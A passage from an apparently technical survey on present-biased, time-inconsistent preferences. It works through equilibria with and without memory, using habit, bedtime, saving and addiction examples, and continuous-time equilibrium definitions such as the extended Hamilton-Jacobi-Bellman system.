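In a staircase, people below the resting point save and people just above it dissave. When Cao and Werning's conditions hold, a staircase can't be part of an equilibrium that covers all levels of wealth. The fixed-share equilibrium is consistent with their result. Setting R(1 − m) = 1 in the equation for the share gives the same threshold for every value of θ, so the curvature of utility affects how fast wealth grows or shrinks but not the direction.

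For β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, the person accumulates wealth if the interest rate is above 7.5% and runs it down if the rate is lower. Without present bias, the threshold would be 5.3%. At an interest rate of 6%, a present-biased saver therefore becomes steadily poorer, while an otherwise identical person without the bias becomes richer.

Cao and Werning found several equilibria in some cases, so the amount saved may be uncertain even when its sign is not. Their result also assumes a constant interest rate. The question seems more open when capital has diminishing returns. Ekeland and Lazrak found a continuum of resting points in a continuous-time growth model, even with smooth saving rules. They attribute this to successive governments being unable to coordinate their expectations.

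### A habit with two equilibria

Multiple equilibria can arise even without the infinitely many wealth levels of a saving problem. Vieille and Weibull's *Multiple solutions under quasi-exponential discounting* (2009) proved that decision problems with only a few states and actions can have several solutions with different payoffs. In these cases, the multiplicity survives any sufficiently small change in the payoffs.

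In the following example of this kind, a person either indulges or abstains in every period. Indulging gives her a habit in the next period, and abstaining leaves her free of it. The table shows her utility in the current period.

| | Abstains | Indulges |
|---|---|---|
| **Free of the habit** | 0 | 4 |
| **Has the habit** | −25 | −1 |

Again let β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95. Quitting the habit is so unpleasant that a self that has it never quits. A free self's choice depends on what it expects.

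Suppose first that free selves abstain. Indulging once would give the present self 4, followed by −1 in every later period. The present self counts the later losses as 13.3. Indulging is therefore worth −9.3 and abstaining is worth 0, so it abstains, as expected.

Now suppose that free selves indulge. Abstaining today only postpones the habit by one period, because tomorrow's self will indulge anyway. The present self values abstaining at about −10.0 and indulging at −9.3, so it indulges, again as expected.

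Both rules are stationary Markov equilibria, and no self is indifferent under either. Every free self is better off under the first rule, and selves with the habit do equally well under both. With β = 1, only the first is still an equilibrium, because a person without present bias would rather postpone the habit even if she knew she would give in tomorrow.

In the good equilibrium, a single lapse would lead to a permanent relapse, and this prospect keeps the person from lapsing. Dong (2025), in *Addiction and Bright-line Rules*, studies this pattern in a richer model, in which past use makes an addictive good more enjoyable at the margin. Heavy past use traps the consumer in excessive use. A consumer with low past use can escape it by adopting a bright-line rule, under which a minor lapse sets off a full relapse. For any Markov equilibrium without such a rule, some equilibrium with a bright-line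 rule makes some selves better off and none worse off.

Economists often deal with multiplicity by keeping only the equilibria that are limits of finite-horizon equilibria. Krusell and colleagues do this and find exactly one such equilibrium in their logarithmic model. When they solved a slightly broader class of models numerically, they found no sign of more than one limit.

In the habit example, however, this rule selects the bad equilibrium. A free self in the last period has no future to protect, so it indulges. The self before it knows this and values indulging at 4 − 0.665 = 3.3 and abstaining at 0.665 × 4 = 2.7, so it indulges too. The same comparison applies at every earlier date, however long the horizon. Abstaining is an equilibrium only because there is always another self whose good behavior is worth protecting. On this theory, a person with a thousand periods left would behave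 differently from one with no last period, which makes it hard to fully accept either the selection rule or the good equilibrium.

The habit carries the effect of today's choice into tomorrow. *Uniqueness in Infinitely Repeated Decision Problems* (Vieille and Weibull, 2002) removes that link by assuming that the person faces the same options in every period, whatever she did before. All her selves then agree on taking the best option every time. Vieille and Weibull proved that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if selves can react to past choices, provided that utility has a lower bound and the discount factor between one period and the next does not fall as the periods become more distant. In the beta-delta model these factors are βδ, δ, δ and so on, so the second condition holds whenever β is at most 1.

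## Strategies that remember past choices

Vieille and Weibull's uniqueness result covers choices whose costs and benefits fall in the same period. When the cost comes later, the selves disagree, and a strategy that reacts to past choices can support behavior that no Markov strategy can.

Suppose a person decides every evening whether to stay up late. Staying up raises her utility by 4 that night and lowers it by 5 the next day, while going to bed early gives her 0. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, tonight's self values staying up at 4 − 0.665 × 5 = 0.675. For any later night, β scales both the gain and the loss, so tonight's self values staying up then in proportion to 4 − 0.95 × 5 = −0.75. Each self therefore wants to stay up on its own night and wants all later selves to go to bed early.

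Tiredness lowers tomorrow's utility by the same amount whatever tomorrow's self does, so it doesn't affect later choices. It is therefore not a state, and a Markov strategy cannot depend on past bedtimes. So each self takes its successors' bedtimes as given and stays up. In the only Markov equilibrium she stays up every night, which the present self values at 0.675 − 13.3 × 0.75 = −9.3, where 13.3 is its total weight on all later nights.

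If strategies can depend on the whole history, one possible rule is "go to bed early if you have never stayed up late, and otherwise stay up". We need to check this rule both when you have never stayed up late and when you have.

- If no self has lapsed, going to bed early leads to early nights for ever, worth 0. Staying up leads to late nights for ever, worth −9.3. The present self goes to bed early.
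- If some self has lapsed, all later selves will stay up whatever happens tonight. Staying up adds 0.675, so the present self stays up too.

The rule is therefore subgame perfect. If staying up gives a pleasure b and costs c the next day, it works whenever

b ≤ δ̂c, where δ̂ = βδ/(1 − δ + βδ).

The effective discount factor δ̂ is the constant factor that would make an ordinary discounter value an unchanging stream of utility as much as this person does. Here it is 0.93, so the rule can prevent staying up when the pleasure of doing so is at most 4.65. For pleasures between 4.65 and 4.75, each self would still like its successors to go to bed early, but would stay up itself even if a permanent relapse followed.

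A shorter punishment is also enough in the example. Suppose two late nights follow a lapse, and early nights then resume whatever happened during those two. The two late nights reduce the lapsing self's payoff by 0.97, which is more than the 0.675 it gains from the lapse. A single late night would reduce it by only 0.50. A rule of copying the previous night would fail, because a self that had stayed up the night before could bring back early nights by going to bed early once, and it would prefer that to late nights forever.

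### Personal rules

The psychologist George Ainslie argued that people control themselves with personal rules such as "always go to bed early", which they keep by treating each choice as a precedent. Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin (2015), in *Supplement to "Poverty and Self-Control"*, interpret a personal rule as the path of an equilibrium with memory. A person stays on the path because she expects a lapse to lead to a wider collapse. In Ainslie's bedtime example, the punishment is ten late nights.

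Other economists, including Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, think a lapse matters because it is evidence about how the person will behave in future. In the bedtime example, she already knows her preferences, so she learns nothing about them from a lapse. A lapse changes what she does later only because her strategy makes her later choices depend on her earlier ones.

*Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) argues that this kind of self-prediction explains willpower without a separate faculty of will. Ainslie accepts that the theory cannot predict a unique choice from a person's incentives. He also prefers hyperbolic discounting to the beta-delta form, because hyperbolic weights fall slowly at long delays and so put more at stake in each choice. One prediction is that people will favor larger, later rewards more often when they see a choice as a test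 case for many similar ones. Ainslie says researchers have studied this prediction less than the others, although it matters most for self-control in practice.

### Computing what the selves can achieve

*Repeated games with present-biased preferences* (Chade, Prokopovych and Smith, 2008) shows how to find all the equilibrium payoffs when several beta-delta players repeat a game forever. The method has two steps because each self discounts the future by β relative to the present, while its predecessor did not apply β between those same periods.

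1. Find the continuation payoffs, which are the values that play from tomorrow onwards can have when we discount by δ alone. A value belongs to this set if some current action, followed by continuation payoffs from the same set, produces it without giving any player a reason to deviate. The solution is the largest set that reproduces itself in this way.
2. Combine current actions with those continuation payoffs again, but now weight the future as the present self does. The results are the equilibrium payoffs.

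In the bedtime example, the continuation payoffs range from −15 to 0 and the present self's payoffs from −9.3 to 0.675. The present self gets its highest payoff by staying up tonight and starting the rule tomorrow. Every self's favorite equilibrium is therefore one in which it stays up late and its successors follow the rule.

With constant-rate discounting, greater patience can only enlarge the set of equilibrium payoffs if the players can condition on a public lottery. In the usual proof, a more patient player's continuation payoff includes part of today's payoff, which is possible only if today's payoff is also a continuation payoff. With present bias, today's payoff may not be one. Suppose a punishment gives a player a payoff of −3 now and 1 in every later period. With the same β and δ as before, the self who takes the loss values the punishment at 0.72 per period on average, while its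 predecessor valued it at 0.80. Raising δ gives the later rewards more weight, so the lowest payoffs can disappear from the set.

Chade and colleagues found that the set of payoffs that players can sustain does not always grow with β or δ. It does grow when the worst outcome that others can force on a player is an equilibrium of the one-period game, as in the prisoner's dilemma. They also found that, among players with the same δ̂, those with a lower β and a higher δ can sustain fewer payoffs, so present bias limits cooperation even when it leaves the value of a constant stream unchanged.

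### Why low wealth can defeat a rule

A saver's rules depend on how much a lapse can damage her future, which varies with her wealth. Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin (2015) showed in *Poverty and Self-Control* that low wealth can therefore undermine self-control and trap a person in poverty. In their model, the saver has beta-delta preferences and power utility, and she earns a fixed return on her wealth. Her wealth includes the value of her future income, but she can borrow against only part of that income, so her wealth cannot fall below a floor B.

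The working-paper version, Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin (2013), considers all subgame-perfect equilibria, with strategies that may depend on past choices in any way. If β is close to 1, some rule lets the person save at every level of wealth, and if β is low enough, no rule lets her save at any level. In intermediate cases, there are two wealth thresholds: wealth that starts below the lower one falls to the floor in every equilibrium, while wealth that starts above the upper one grows without limit in some equilibrium.

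Intuitively, a person close to the floor has little left to squander, so the threat of a binge cannot deter her. This argument is incomplete because the worst credible punishment becomes milder at some higher levels of wealth. The proof instead uses the fact that only the ratio of wealth to the floor, B, matters. If a person can hold her wealth at some level S forever, S can serve as a new floor, and any rule that works at wealth A has a counterpart at A × S/B.

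Suppose she could save just above the floor, and let S be the first level at which saving stops. She could hold her wealth at S, so the scaled-up rules would let her save just above S as well, and saving would not stop there. Therefore, if saving fails anywhere, it must fail near the floor. At higher levels, her rules can also include the threat of a fall below S, which eventually makes growth possible. Bernheim and colleagues could not prove that the two thresholds coincide, although they found no example with repeated switches between saving and dissaving.

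In one of their numerical examples, β is 0.4, δ is 0.8 and the return is 30%. By Cao and Werning's threshold, wealth could grow without limit in a Markov equilibrium only if the return exceeded 62.5%. When strategies can depend on past choices, a person who starts with enough wealth can keep saving even with a 30% return.

In the worst punishments, a person who lapses goes on the largest credible binge for one period and then returns to roughly the best available path. If the punishing self likes two continuations equally and one gives it an extra unit of utility now, that one must give 1/β = 2.5 units less later. The earlier self doesn't apply β between those periods, so it counts a net loss of 1.5. Moving consumption into the binge therefore makes the punishment harsher for the self it has to deter without making it less attractive to the self that carries it out.

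Commitment devices can interfere with such rules. Locking money away raises the floor, which protects a poor saver but makes a lapse less harmful for a richer one. Bernheim and colleagues suggest accounts that lock up savings until the person reaches a target and then release all of the money. Easier credit lowers the floor. It can help some people escape the trap by making their rules more credible, but those who remain in it fall further into debt.

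### Bright lines

A Markov strategy can enforce a personal rule if the state keeps a record of lapses, as in the habit example. In Dong's model of addiction, the state is a stock of past use that changes according to

s′ = ρs + a,

where a is current use and ρ is the fraction of the stock that carries over. A larger stock lowers utility but increases the craving for more. A bright line is a level of the stock at which the person would stay. From just below the line, her stock rises back to it, and from just above, it keeps rising to a much higher level.

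Dong calls long-run use excessive if it exceeds the level that a time-consistent person with discount factor δ̂ would choose. For a sufficiently patient consumer, only a bright line prevents excessive use, and only if she starts at or below the line. Without a line, later selves gradually undo a small increase in the stock, so the present self has little reason to resist using more. If the stock rises just above a line, later selves increase it further. The present self dislikes their extra use more than they do, so she has more reason not to cross the line.

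To compare welfare, Dong also assumes that past use increases craving strongly enough. He then takes any equilibrium without a bright line and replaces it, only below some level of the stock, with one in which the person never crosses the line. No self is worse off at or above the line, or for some distance below it. But behavior above the line is the same in both equilibria, so a heavy user gains nothing. When the line is at complete abstinence, no self is worse off at any starting stock.

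Moderation is possible if the long-run discount factor, δ, is high enough given the person's degree of present bias. She can then settle at the consumption level that someone with the same δ and no present bias would choose, or somewhat below it, but she can stay there only by following a bright-line rule. Dong gives anorexia as an example of a rule that leads to dangerously low consumption.

Bright lines above zero are also fragile. A person at such a line must be indifferent between staying and bingeing. If she strictly preferred to stay, a self slightly above the line would go back to it, so the threat of relapse would not be credible. Because she is indifferent, any unexpected rise in craving pushes her over the line. At complete abstinence, no later self can erase a first use, so she can strictly prefer to abstain and can withstand a small shock. Dong suggests that this may explain why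 over 90% of US addiction treatment programs are based on abstinence.

### Forgiving a lapse

The rule with permanent late nights is weak because the selves would do better to forgive a lapse than to punish it. After a lapse, the present self expects a payoff of −9.3, whereas it and its successors would all get 0 if they ignored the lapse and went to bed early. A self that expects forgiveness can stay up tonight, gain 0.675 and lose nothing later, so the rule no longer deters lapses. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out the threat, because it requires only that no single self gain by departing from the rule alone.

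*Reconsideration-proofness* (Kocherlakota, 1996) proposed a stricter condition, which *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria* (Nozawa, 2015) divides into three requirements. The strategy must be subgame perfect, it must give the current self the same payoff after every history, and no strategy that meets the first two requirements can give a higher payoff. If payoffs differed between histories, a self facing a lower payoff would switch to the continuation with a higher one.

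If the person can only stay up fully or not at all, this condition rules out early nights. After a lapse, the next self would have to get 0, as it does on the equilibrium path, so it and all its successors would have to go to bed early, and the lapse would go unpunished. Only the equilibrium with permanent late nights meets the condition.

The answer changes if she can choose how late to stay up, from 0 for an early night to 1 for a full late night, with pleasure and harm both proportional to that number. One possible rule is to stay up 59% as late as the night before. Under this rule, a person who has never lapsed goes to bed early. After one full late night, the next nights start at 0.59, 0.35 and 0.21. The lapsing self's loss from those later nights exactly equals the 0.675 it gained. The same calculation holds for every later self, so each one gets 0 after any history and has no reason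 to start again. No strategy that treats all histories equally can give more than 0. Nozawa works through a similar example from Kocherlakota, in which each action is half of the one before.

The rule is fragile because each self is indifferent between all bedtimes, so a slightly stronger temptation would break it. The definition also assumes that past choices leave behind no state that affects later payoffs, whereas in a saving problem a person's payoff depends on her wealth. A later paper discusses cases with state variables in which no reconsideration-proof equilibrium exists.

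Asheim used Joseph Greenberg's theory of social situations, which allows for revisions of a whole plan. He treats one person's consistent planning and a group's resistance to renegotiation as instances of the same concept. *Revision proofness* (Ales and Sleet, 2014) requires a strategy to withstand joint deviations by several players in a dynasty. This rules out any path that can be sustained only by threatening continuations that are worse than some alternative. In an important class of games, however, carefully chosen punishments allow many subgame-perfect paths to survive, and sometimes all of them.

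The two-night punishment shows how a self can prefer punishing a lapse to forgiving it. The self that follows the lapse gets 0.18 from two late nights and nothing from going to bed early immediately. It would most like to stay up tonight and have its successor go to bed early, but the successor would then give up a late night that it values at 0.675. Bernheim and colleagues make a similar point about binges, which the punishing self enjoys.

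They also draw on Ainslie for a different answer. He described a man who must shine his shoes before breakfast or give up shining them altogether. The man may revise his rule, but not just before he is due to shine them, because he would see the revision as a lapse. A punishment that lasts only one period fits this principle, since the person cannot revise the rule for the current period and has nothing left to revise once it ends.

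### The dispute over the Markov restriction

Most work on present bias nonetheless uses Markov strategies, partly to avoid relying on self-punishment. This restriction gives more precise predictions. In the bedtime example, Markov strategies lead only to late nights, whereas strategies with memory also allow early nights and many patterns in between.

Another objection is that people's lives are finite. If they know which night is the last, the rule unravels backwards from it, as abstaining did in the habit example. Bernheim and colleagues reply that a rule can survive if people ignore very small gains, or if the chance of continuing declines over time but never reaches zero. The permanent rule in the bedtime example would survive even if every night had a one-in-ten chance of being the last, since this lowers δ only to 0.855.

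Benhabib and Bisin (2005), in *Modeling internal commitment mechanisms and self-control*, object that restricting people to Markov strategies assumes they have no self-control. The experiments that established present bias cannot justify this assumption, because their designers deliberately avoided choices that required self-control. The objection seems right about those experiments, but it does not show that people use strategies with memory. In Benhabib and Bisin's own model, a person resists an impulse when the regret she would avoid outweighs the effort of keeping her attention on a goal. This is closer to resolute choice, or sticking to a plan because one has made it, than to a system of punishments.

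Bernheim and colleagues add that Markov equilibria are not always simpler. In their saving model, these equilibria usually involve several jumps and are harder to compute than the main features of the full set of equilibria. Dong uses Markov strategies because they can produce a permanent relapse, which he thinks describes addiction better than Bernheim and colleagues' worst punishments, in which a binge lasts at most two periods.

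## Equilibrium in continuous time

In a model with periods, each self controls enough time for its choice to matter. In continuous time, the self at date t controls a single instant. Suppose that a person's wealth k earns interest at the rate r and she consumes at the rate c, so that

dk/dt = rk − c.

If she changes c at only one instant, the change lasts for no time, so it affects neither the path of her wealth nor her total utility, which is an integral over time. No self could gain by deviating, so every strategy would be an equilibrium, however wasteful. *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time* (Björk, Khapko and Murgoci, 2016) points out that the same problem arises when random shocks also affect the state.

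### Giving each self a short interval

Strotz let each self control a short interval and held later consumption fixed. Ekeland and Lazrak (2006), in *Being serious about non-commitment*, also used a short interval but held the later selves' strategy fixed. The self at date t forms a coalition with all the selves up to t + ε and commits them to an action, while all later selves follow the announced strategy. Ekeland and Lazrak compared this to Aumann's model of a market with a continuum of traders, in which no single trader can affect the price but a small group can, roughly in proportion to its size. In 2010, Björk and Murgoci extended the definition to problems with random shocks.

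Let û be a closed-loop strategy that gives an action for every date t and state x. Write J(t, x; û) for the expected utility of the self at date t and state x if everyone follows û from then on. For any other strategy a, let aε mean "follow a from t to t + ε, and û afterwards". Then û is an equilibrium if, for every t, x and a,

lim sup [J(t, x; aε) − J(t, x; û)] / ε ≤ 0 as ε shrinks to zero.

The fraction is the gain per unit of time from departing. The limit superior is the ordinary limit whenever that exists. We have to divide by ε because the gain goes to zero in most models, whatever the person does during the interval.

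He and Zhou show that, if û is smooth enough, this limit depends only on the action that a prescribes at date t, so we need only check departures to a constant action.

Since the condition applies at every state, it corresponds to subgame perfection. A weaker version, like Peleg and Yaari's, applies only at states the person can reach from her actual starting point. In a 2020 study of an investor who wants to maximise the median of her final wealth, He and co-authors found strategies that are equilibria from one starting wealth but not from some others.

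### A discount function that drops once

Ekeland and Lazrak apply their definition to a consumer with an infinite horizon. The consumer weights utility s years ahead by e^(−ρs) during the present, which lasts τ years, and by βe^(−ρs) after that. Wealth k includes the value of future wages.

With logarithmic utility, we can find the equilibrium directly. Suppose later selves consume a fraction λ of their wealth per year, and the present self consumes at rate c for a short time ε.

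1. During the interval, the present self gains ε[ln c − ln(λk)].
2. Its successors start with less wealth, by a fraction (c − λk)ε/k. They consume a fixed share of what they find, so consumption is lower by this fraction at every later date, and so is its logarithm by the same amount.
3. Write Λ for the total of the present self's weights on all later dates. The loss in future utility is Λ(c − λk)ε/k.

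The gain per unit of time is therefore

ln(c/λk) − Λ(c − λk)/k,

which is largest at c = k/Λ. The present self has no reason to depart only if λ = 1/Λ. Adding up the weights gives

λ = ρ / [1 − (1 − β)e^(−ρτ)].

For β = 0.7 and ρ = 5% a year, the consumer spends the following share of her wealth.

| How long the present lasts | Share consumed per year |
|---|---|
| An instant (the limit as τ goes to 0) | 7.14% |
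| 1 year | 7.00% |
| 10 years | 6.11% |
| For ever | 5.00% |

Strotz's formula would give 5% no matter how soon the drop came or how large it was, because a drop at any distance beyond zero does not change the discount function's slope at zero.

If the present lasts a year, the first self's precommitted plan is to consume 7.00% at first, let the share rise to 7.14% by the end of the year, then cut it to 5% and keep it there. In equilibrium the share never falls to 5%, because every self is at the beginning of its own year.

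For power utility, Ekeland and Lazrak show that an equilibrium with a constant share also exists. The share solves

θ − (1 − β)e^(−qτ) = [ρ + (θ − 1)r]/λ, where q = ρ + (1 − θ)(λ − r).

With θ = 2 and a one-year present, the person consumes 8.7% of her wealth per year if the interest rate is 10%, and her wealth grows by 1.3% per year. If the interest rate is 6%, she consumes 6.4% and her wealth slowly shrinks. She consumes exactly her interest when r = 1/Λ, which is 7.0% here. This threshold is the same for every θ, as in the model with periods.

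### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

To solve less convenient problems, we need an equation for the value function. In ordinary control theory this is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, the continuous-time version of the Bellman equation. For a saver with a constant discount rate ρ, it is

ρV(k) = max over c of [u(c) + V′(k)(rk − c)].

We can read the equation as an asset-pricing equation in which V is the price, current utility is the dividend, and the last term is the capital gain. When the saver chooses the best action, her required return, ρV, must equal the dividend plus the capital gain.

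The equation works because the saver an instant later values the asset as she does now. With a general discount function h, this is no longer true. For an infinite horizon, Ekeland and Lazrak replace the left side and obtain

−∫ h′(s) u(cₛ) ds = max over c of [u(c) + V′(k)(rk − c)],

where cₛ is what the equilibrium strategy leads the person to consume s years from now, and the integral runs over all s from 0 onwards. Each future utility now has its own discount rate, −h′(s)/h(s). If all these rates equal ρ, the left side is ρV again.

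The new term is non-local, meaning that evaluating it at one level of wealth requires knowing the whole path that starts there. This makes the equation much harder to solve, but it also corrects the error in Strotz's formula, since discount rates at all distances now matter. For positive utilities, dividing the left side by V gives an average of those rates, weighted by discounted utility.

### The extended system

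Björk and colleagues wrote down a more general system. In one dimension, the state X drifts at the rate μ and receives random shocks of size σ, and the action u may affect both. The self at date t and state x maximises

E[∫ C ds + F] + G(E[X_T]),

where C is utility along the way, F is utility from the final state X_T, and G is a function of the expected final state. All three may also depend on the date and state of the self that is making the judgement. We call that date τ and that state y, to keep them apart from the date t and state x of the situation being judged.

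The system has three unknown functions.

- H(τ, y, t, x) is the expected utility from C and F if everyone follows û from date t and state x, judged by the self at date τ and state y.
- g(t, x) is the expected final state if everyone follows û.
- V(t, x) is the equilibrium value, which equals H + G when the judging self is the one at t and x.

The first two, H and g, are forecasts under a known strategy. For a fixed judge, H falls on average at the rate at which the person collects C, while the expected value of g stays constant. At the final date, H equals F and g equals the state.

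The equation for V, written here for a single state variable, is

max over u of { C + 𝒜V − 𝒟(H + G) − σ²(H_xy + G_yz·g_x) − ½σ²G_zz·g_x² } = 0.

𝒜V is the expected rate of change of V under the action u. 𝒟(H + G) is the expected rate of change of H + G if only the judge's date and state change. Subscripts denote derivatives, and z is the expected final state inside G. Without the last three terms, this is the ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. They are needed because V at the next instant is the next self's value, whereas the present self judges the next situation by its own preferences.

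| Added term | What it corrects |
|---|---|
| 𝒟(H + G) | The next self judges from a later date and a different state. |
| σ²(H_xy + G_yz·g_x) | The same shock changes both the situation and the preferences used to judge it. |
| ½σ²G_zz·g_x² | The next self treats the outcome of the current shock as settled. |

The third correction applies to an investor who dislikes variance in her final wealth. Suppose two coin tosses will each add 1 to the variance. Before the first toss she faces a variance of 2, and after it only 1, because she knows the first result. Her V therefore tends to rise as risks pass. The last term subtracts that rise, because a self that used V uncorrected would underestimate the harm of taking a risk now.

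According to He and Zhou, the first two terms vanish if preferences do not depend on the judge's date or state, and the third vanishes if G is linear. If preferences depend only on the date, as with a discount function, only the first term remains. In the saving problem, this term produces the non-local integral.

Björk and colleagues derived the system informally, by dividing time into steps and shrinking them. They then proved a verification theorem, which states that if V, H and g are smooth enough and solve the system, the maximising strategy is an equilibrium and V is its value. They conjectured that every equilibrium with a smooth value also solves the system, but did not try to prove it. He and Zhou present a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, but only among strategies that meet certain smoothness requirements, so an equilibrium outside that class might not satisfy it.

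Björk and colleagues also proved that every problem of this kind is equivalent, in a strong sense, to an ordinary, time-consistent problem. In the logarithmic example with a one-year present, the equivalent consumer discounts at a constant 7.0% a year.

### Weak, regular and strong equilibrium

The definition with the limit has a gap. If departing from the strategy for a time ε gains ε², the gain per unit of time is ε, which goes to zero, so the strategy passes the test even though a self would gain by departing for any length of time.

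This can matter a great deal. Suppose a walker can move along a road at up to 1 km an hour until evening, and each self's utility is the square of the distance between where it stands now and where the walker ends the day. If all later selves stand still, a self that walks at full speed for ε hours ends up ε km away and gains ε². Always standing still is therefore an equilibrium by the definition, even though every self would rather walk. If they all walked in the same direction at full speed, a self with ten hours left would get 100 instead of 0.

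Huang and Zhou and, separately, He and Jiang proposed a stricter condition in 2019. In a strong equilibrium, for every date, state and alternative strategy, there is some length of time such that switching to the alternative for any shorter period brings no gain. He and Zhou call the original concept weak equilibrium. Always walking in one direction is a strong equilibrium, and standing still is only a weak one.

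Strong equilibrium is too demanding for some standard problems. He and Jiang proved that none exists in Ekeland and Pirvu's 2008 problem of consumption and investment with non-constant discounting, or in two portfolio problems by Basak and Chabakauri and by Björk, Murgoci and Zhou.

The consumer with the one-year present shows how this can happen. With logarithmic utility, the way later selves divide their wealth affects only a constant. A self that controls consumption for a time ε would therefore prefer its precommitted shares, which start at 7.00% and gradually rise. The equilibrium share stays at 7.00%, so deviating from it always brings a gain, but for short intervals the gain is proportional to ε³. Even a self that controlled a full year would gain only about as much as from an extra $5 per $1 million of wealth. It seems unreasonable to reject the strategy over such a small gain.

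He and Jiang's regular equilibrium lies between the weak and strong equilibria. It applies the strong test only to alternatives whose first action differs from the equilibrium action. The consumer's strategy passes, because consuming anything other than 7.00% at the start brings a loss over a short enough interval. Standing still is not a regular equilibrium, because walking is a different first action. He and Jiang showed that regular equilibria exist in all three problems that have no strong equilibrium.

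Huang and Zhou proved that strong equilibria exist, under certain conditions, for a person who controls how quickly a system moves at random between a finite number of states.

### Cutting time into short periods

Another way to define equilibrium is Pollak's method, in which each self controls one period and the periods become ever shorter. In 2012, Jiongmin Yong developed this approach for problems with random shocks, and in 2017, Wei, Yong and Yu extended it to more general objectives.

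If the consumer with the one-year present has logarithmic utility, the self in charge of a period uses its precommitted shares until the period ends, and the next self starts again at 7.00%. With ten-year periods, the person consumes about 7% in the first year of each period and 5% in the other nine. With one-year periods, the share rises from 7.00% to 7.14% during each period and returns to 7.00% at the start of the next. With monthly periods, it never exceeds 7.01%. In the limit, as periods shrink toward zero, it stays at 7.00%, which agrees with the definition based on short departures.

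More generally, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Equilibrium under Time-Inconsistency* that the equation obtained from the limit of short periods is equivalent to the extended system after some transformations. This equivalence does not prove that every sequence of discrete equilibria converges. Luttmer and Mariotti had established convergence for saving rules that are proportional to wealth, and Ekeland and Lazrak (2008) suspected that it holds for other rules. Ekeland and Lazrak preferred the direct definition because it requires only ordinary calculus and no convergence theorem.

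### When an equilibrium exists

As in the saving game without a last period, an equilibrium is a fixed point. A guess for û determines H and g, which determine the best action at every date and state, and that action must again be û. He and Zhou explain that this mapping is highly nonlinear and that the strategy must be smooth enough for the equations to apply. Most studies avoid the problem by guessing the form of the solution and then verifying it.

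Early general results were modest. Ekeland and Lazrak reported a theorem by Ekeland and Louis Nirenberg for problems without shocks. Under this theorem, their equation has a solution near the final date and near any given level of capital if all the functions involved are analytic (equal to their power series near every point). Björk and colleagues wrote that they had "no idea about how to proceed" on existence and uniqueness in their system.

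Stronger results assume that the action does not affect volatility, so the person can steer the state but can't change the size of the shocks. Yong proved existence in 2012 under this assumption. He also required that shocks reach the state in every direction, that preferences depend on the judge's date but not on its state, and that the term G be absent. Wei, Yong and Yu in 2017 and Wang and Yong in 2019 allowed more general objectives but kept the restrictions on volatility. Hernández and Possamaï proved existence in 2020 for strategies that may depend on the whole path of the state, again with volatility outside the person's control.

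Assuming that the action doesn't affect volatility helps because the best action then depends on the slope of the value function but not its curvature. If the action changed volatility, a small error in the curvature could change the strategy, which would change the curvature again. The shocks also help because they smooth out kinks in the value function, much as production uncertainty did in Bernheim and Ray's model.

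All four groups also proved that the equilibrium is unique in their settings. But the assumption excludes an investor who chooses how many shares to hold, because holding more makes her wealth more volatile. Proving that an equilibrium exists in such problems still usually depends on finding an explicit solution.

### Many smooth equilibria

Without shocks, there can be more than one equilibrium even when everything is smooth. In Ekeland and Lazrak's growth model, a government adds up the lifetime utilities of people alive now and those not yet born. It discounts future generations at one rate, while people discount their own later years at another. The government's discount function is therefore a mixture of two exponentials, so successive governments disagree.

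For this discount function, the non-local equation reduces to a pair of ordinary differential equations. Ekeland and Lazrak use them to prove that there are many equilibria, each with a differentiable saving rule, and that capital can settle at any level within some open interval. If the two discount rates are equal, the interval shrinks to a single point. A small departure from constant discounting thus leads to only a small range of outcomes.

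Ekeland and Lazrak also consider what would happen if the governments could agree to move to a better equilibrium. They adapt Kocherlakota's condition to continuous time and find that it selects the equilibrium in which capital converges to the highest of these levels.

### Randomised actions

Wang and colleagues proved in 2026 that an equilibrium exists if each self can randomise, so that a strategy gives a probability distribution over actions for every state. The horizon is infinite, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and volatility is again outside the person's control.

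1. Add a bonus to the person's utility equal to a number λ times the entropy of her distribution, a measure of how widely it spreads over the actions. (This λ has nothing to do with the share of wealth consumed.) The best distribution then gives each action a probability density proportional to e^(score/λ), where the score combines the action's immediate reward with its effect on future value through the drift.
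2. A small change in the value function now changes the distribution only slightly, so behavior can no longer jump. A fixed-point theorem shows that an equilibrium exists for every positive λ.
3. Let λ go to zero. Some of the bounds on the value functions do not depend on λ, so a sequence of these equilibria has a limit. Wang and colleagues prove that the limit is an equilibrium of the original problem, without the bonus.

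If there are only two actions, with scores of 1.1 and 1, the person chooses the better one 73% of the time when λ = 0.1 and almost always when λ = 0.01. But if the difference between the scores shrinks along with λ, she may keep randomising in the limit. This is why the theorem guarantees an equilibrium in randomised strategies, but not necessarily one in which every self picks a single action.

The limiting value function may have second derivatives only in a weaker sense than earlier verification theorems required, so Wang and colleagues had to prove a new one. The entropy bonus comes from reinforcement learning, where it rewards a program for trying a variety of actions. Their result gives some justification for using a small bonus in learning algorithms when preferences are time-inconsistent, because the equilibria with the bonus converge to an equilibrium without it as the bonus shrinks.

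### Preferences that change with the state

In Wang and colleagues' model, preferences change only because time passes. *Here, there and everywhere* deals with preferences that depend on the current state, such as those of an investor whose risk aversion changes with her wealth, or who resets her target based on her current position. The walker had preferences of this kind. Since the state moves at random, the person can't know her later preferences in advance.

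The paper solves this by using a family of value functions, one for each possible reference state y. Each function gives the value of the future as a person whose reference state is fixed at y would judge it. At any moment, the equilibrium value comes from the function whose y equals the current state, so the person moves from one function to another as the state changes.

This leads to an extended version of Bellman's principle. The equilibrium value today is the highest expected sum of the utility she collects until some later date and the equilibrium value at that date, minus corrections for the change in her preferences in between. When preferences do not depend on the state, the corrections vanish and the ordinary principle holds.

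Earlier work on state-dependent preferences mostly proved that a smooth solution of the extended system gives an equilibrium. *Here, there and everywhere* also proves the converse for equilibria with smooth value functions. It replaces the extended system with backward stochastic differential equations, which start from a random final value and work back to the present. It shows that these equations have a unique solution under certain conditions, including a limit on how sharply they respond to changes in the unknowns.

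The same theory covers discount functions if we treat the current time as part of the state. A person who discounts at a non-constant rate then has the current date as their reference point. But the theory again requires that the action not affect volatility, and Wang and colleagues also leave controlled volatility to future work.

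## Where open-loop and closed-loop solutions part: linear-quadratic and portfolio problems

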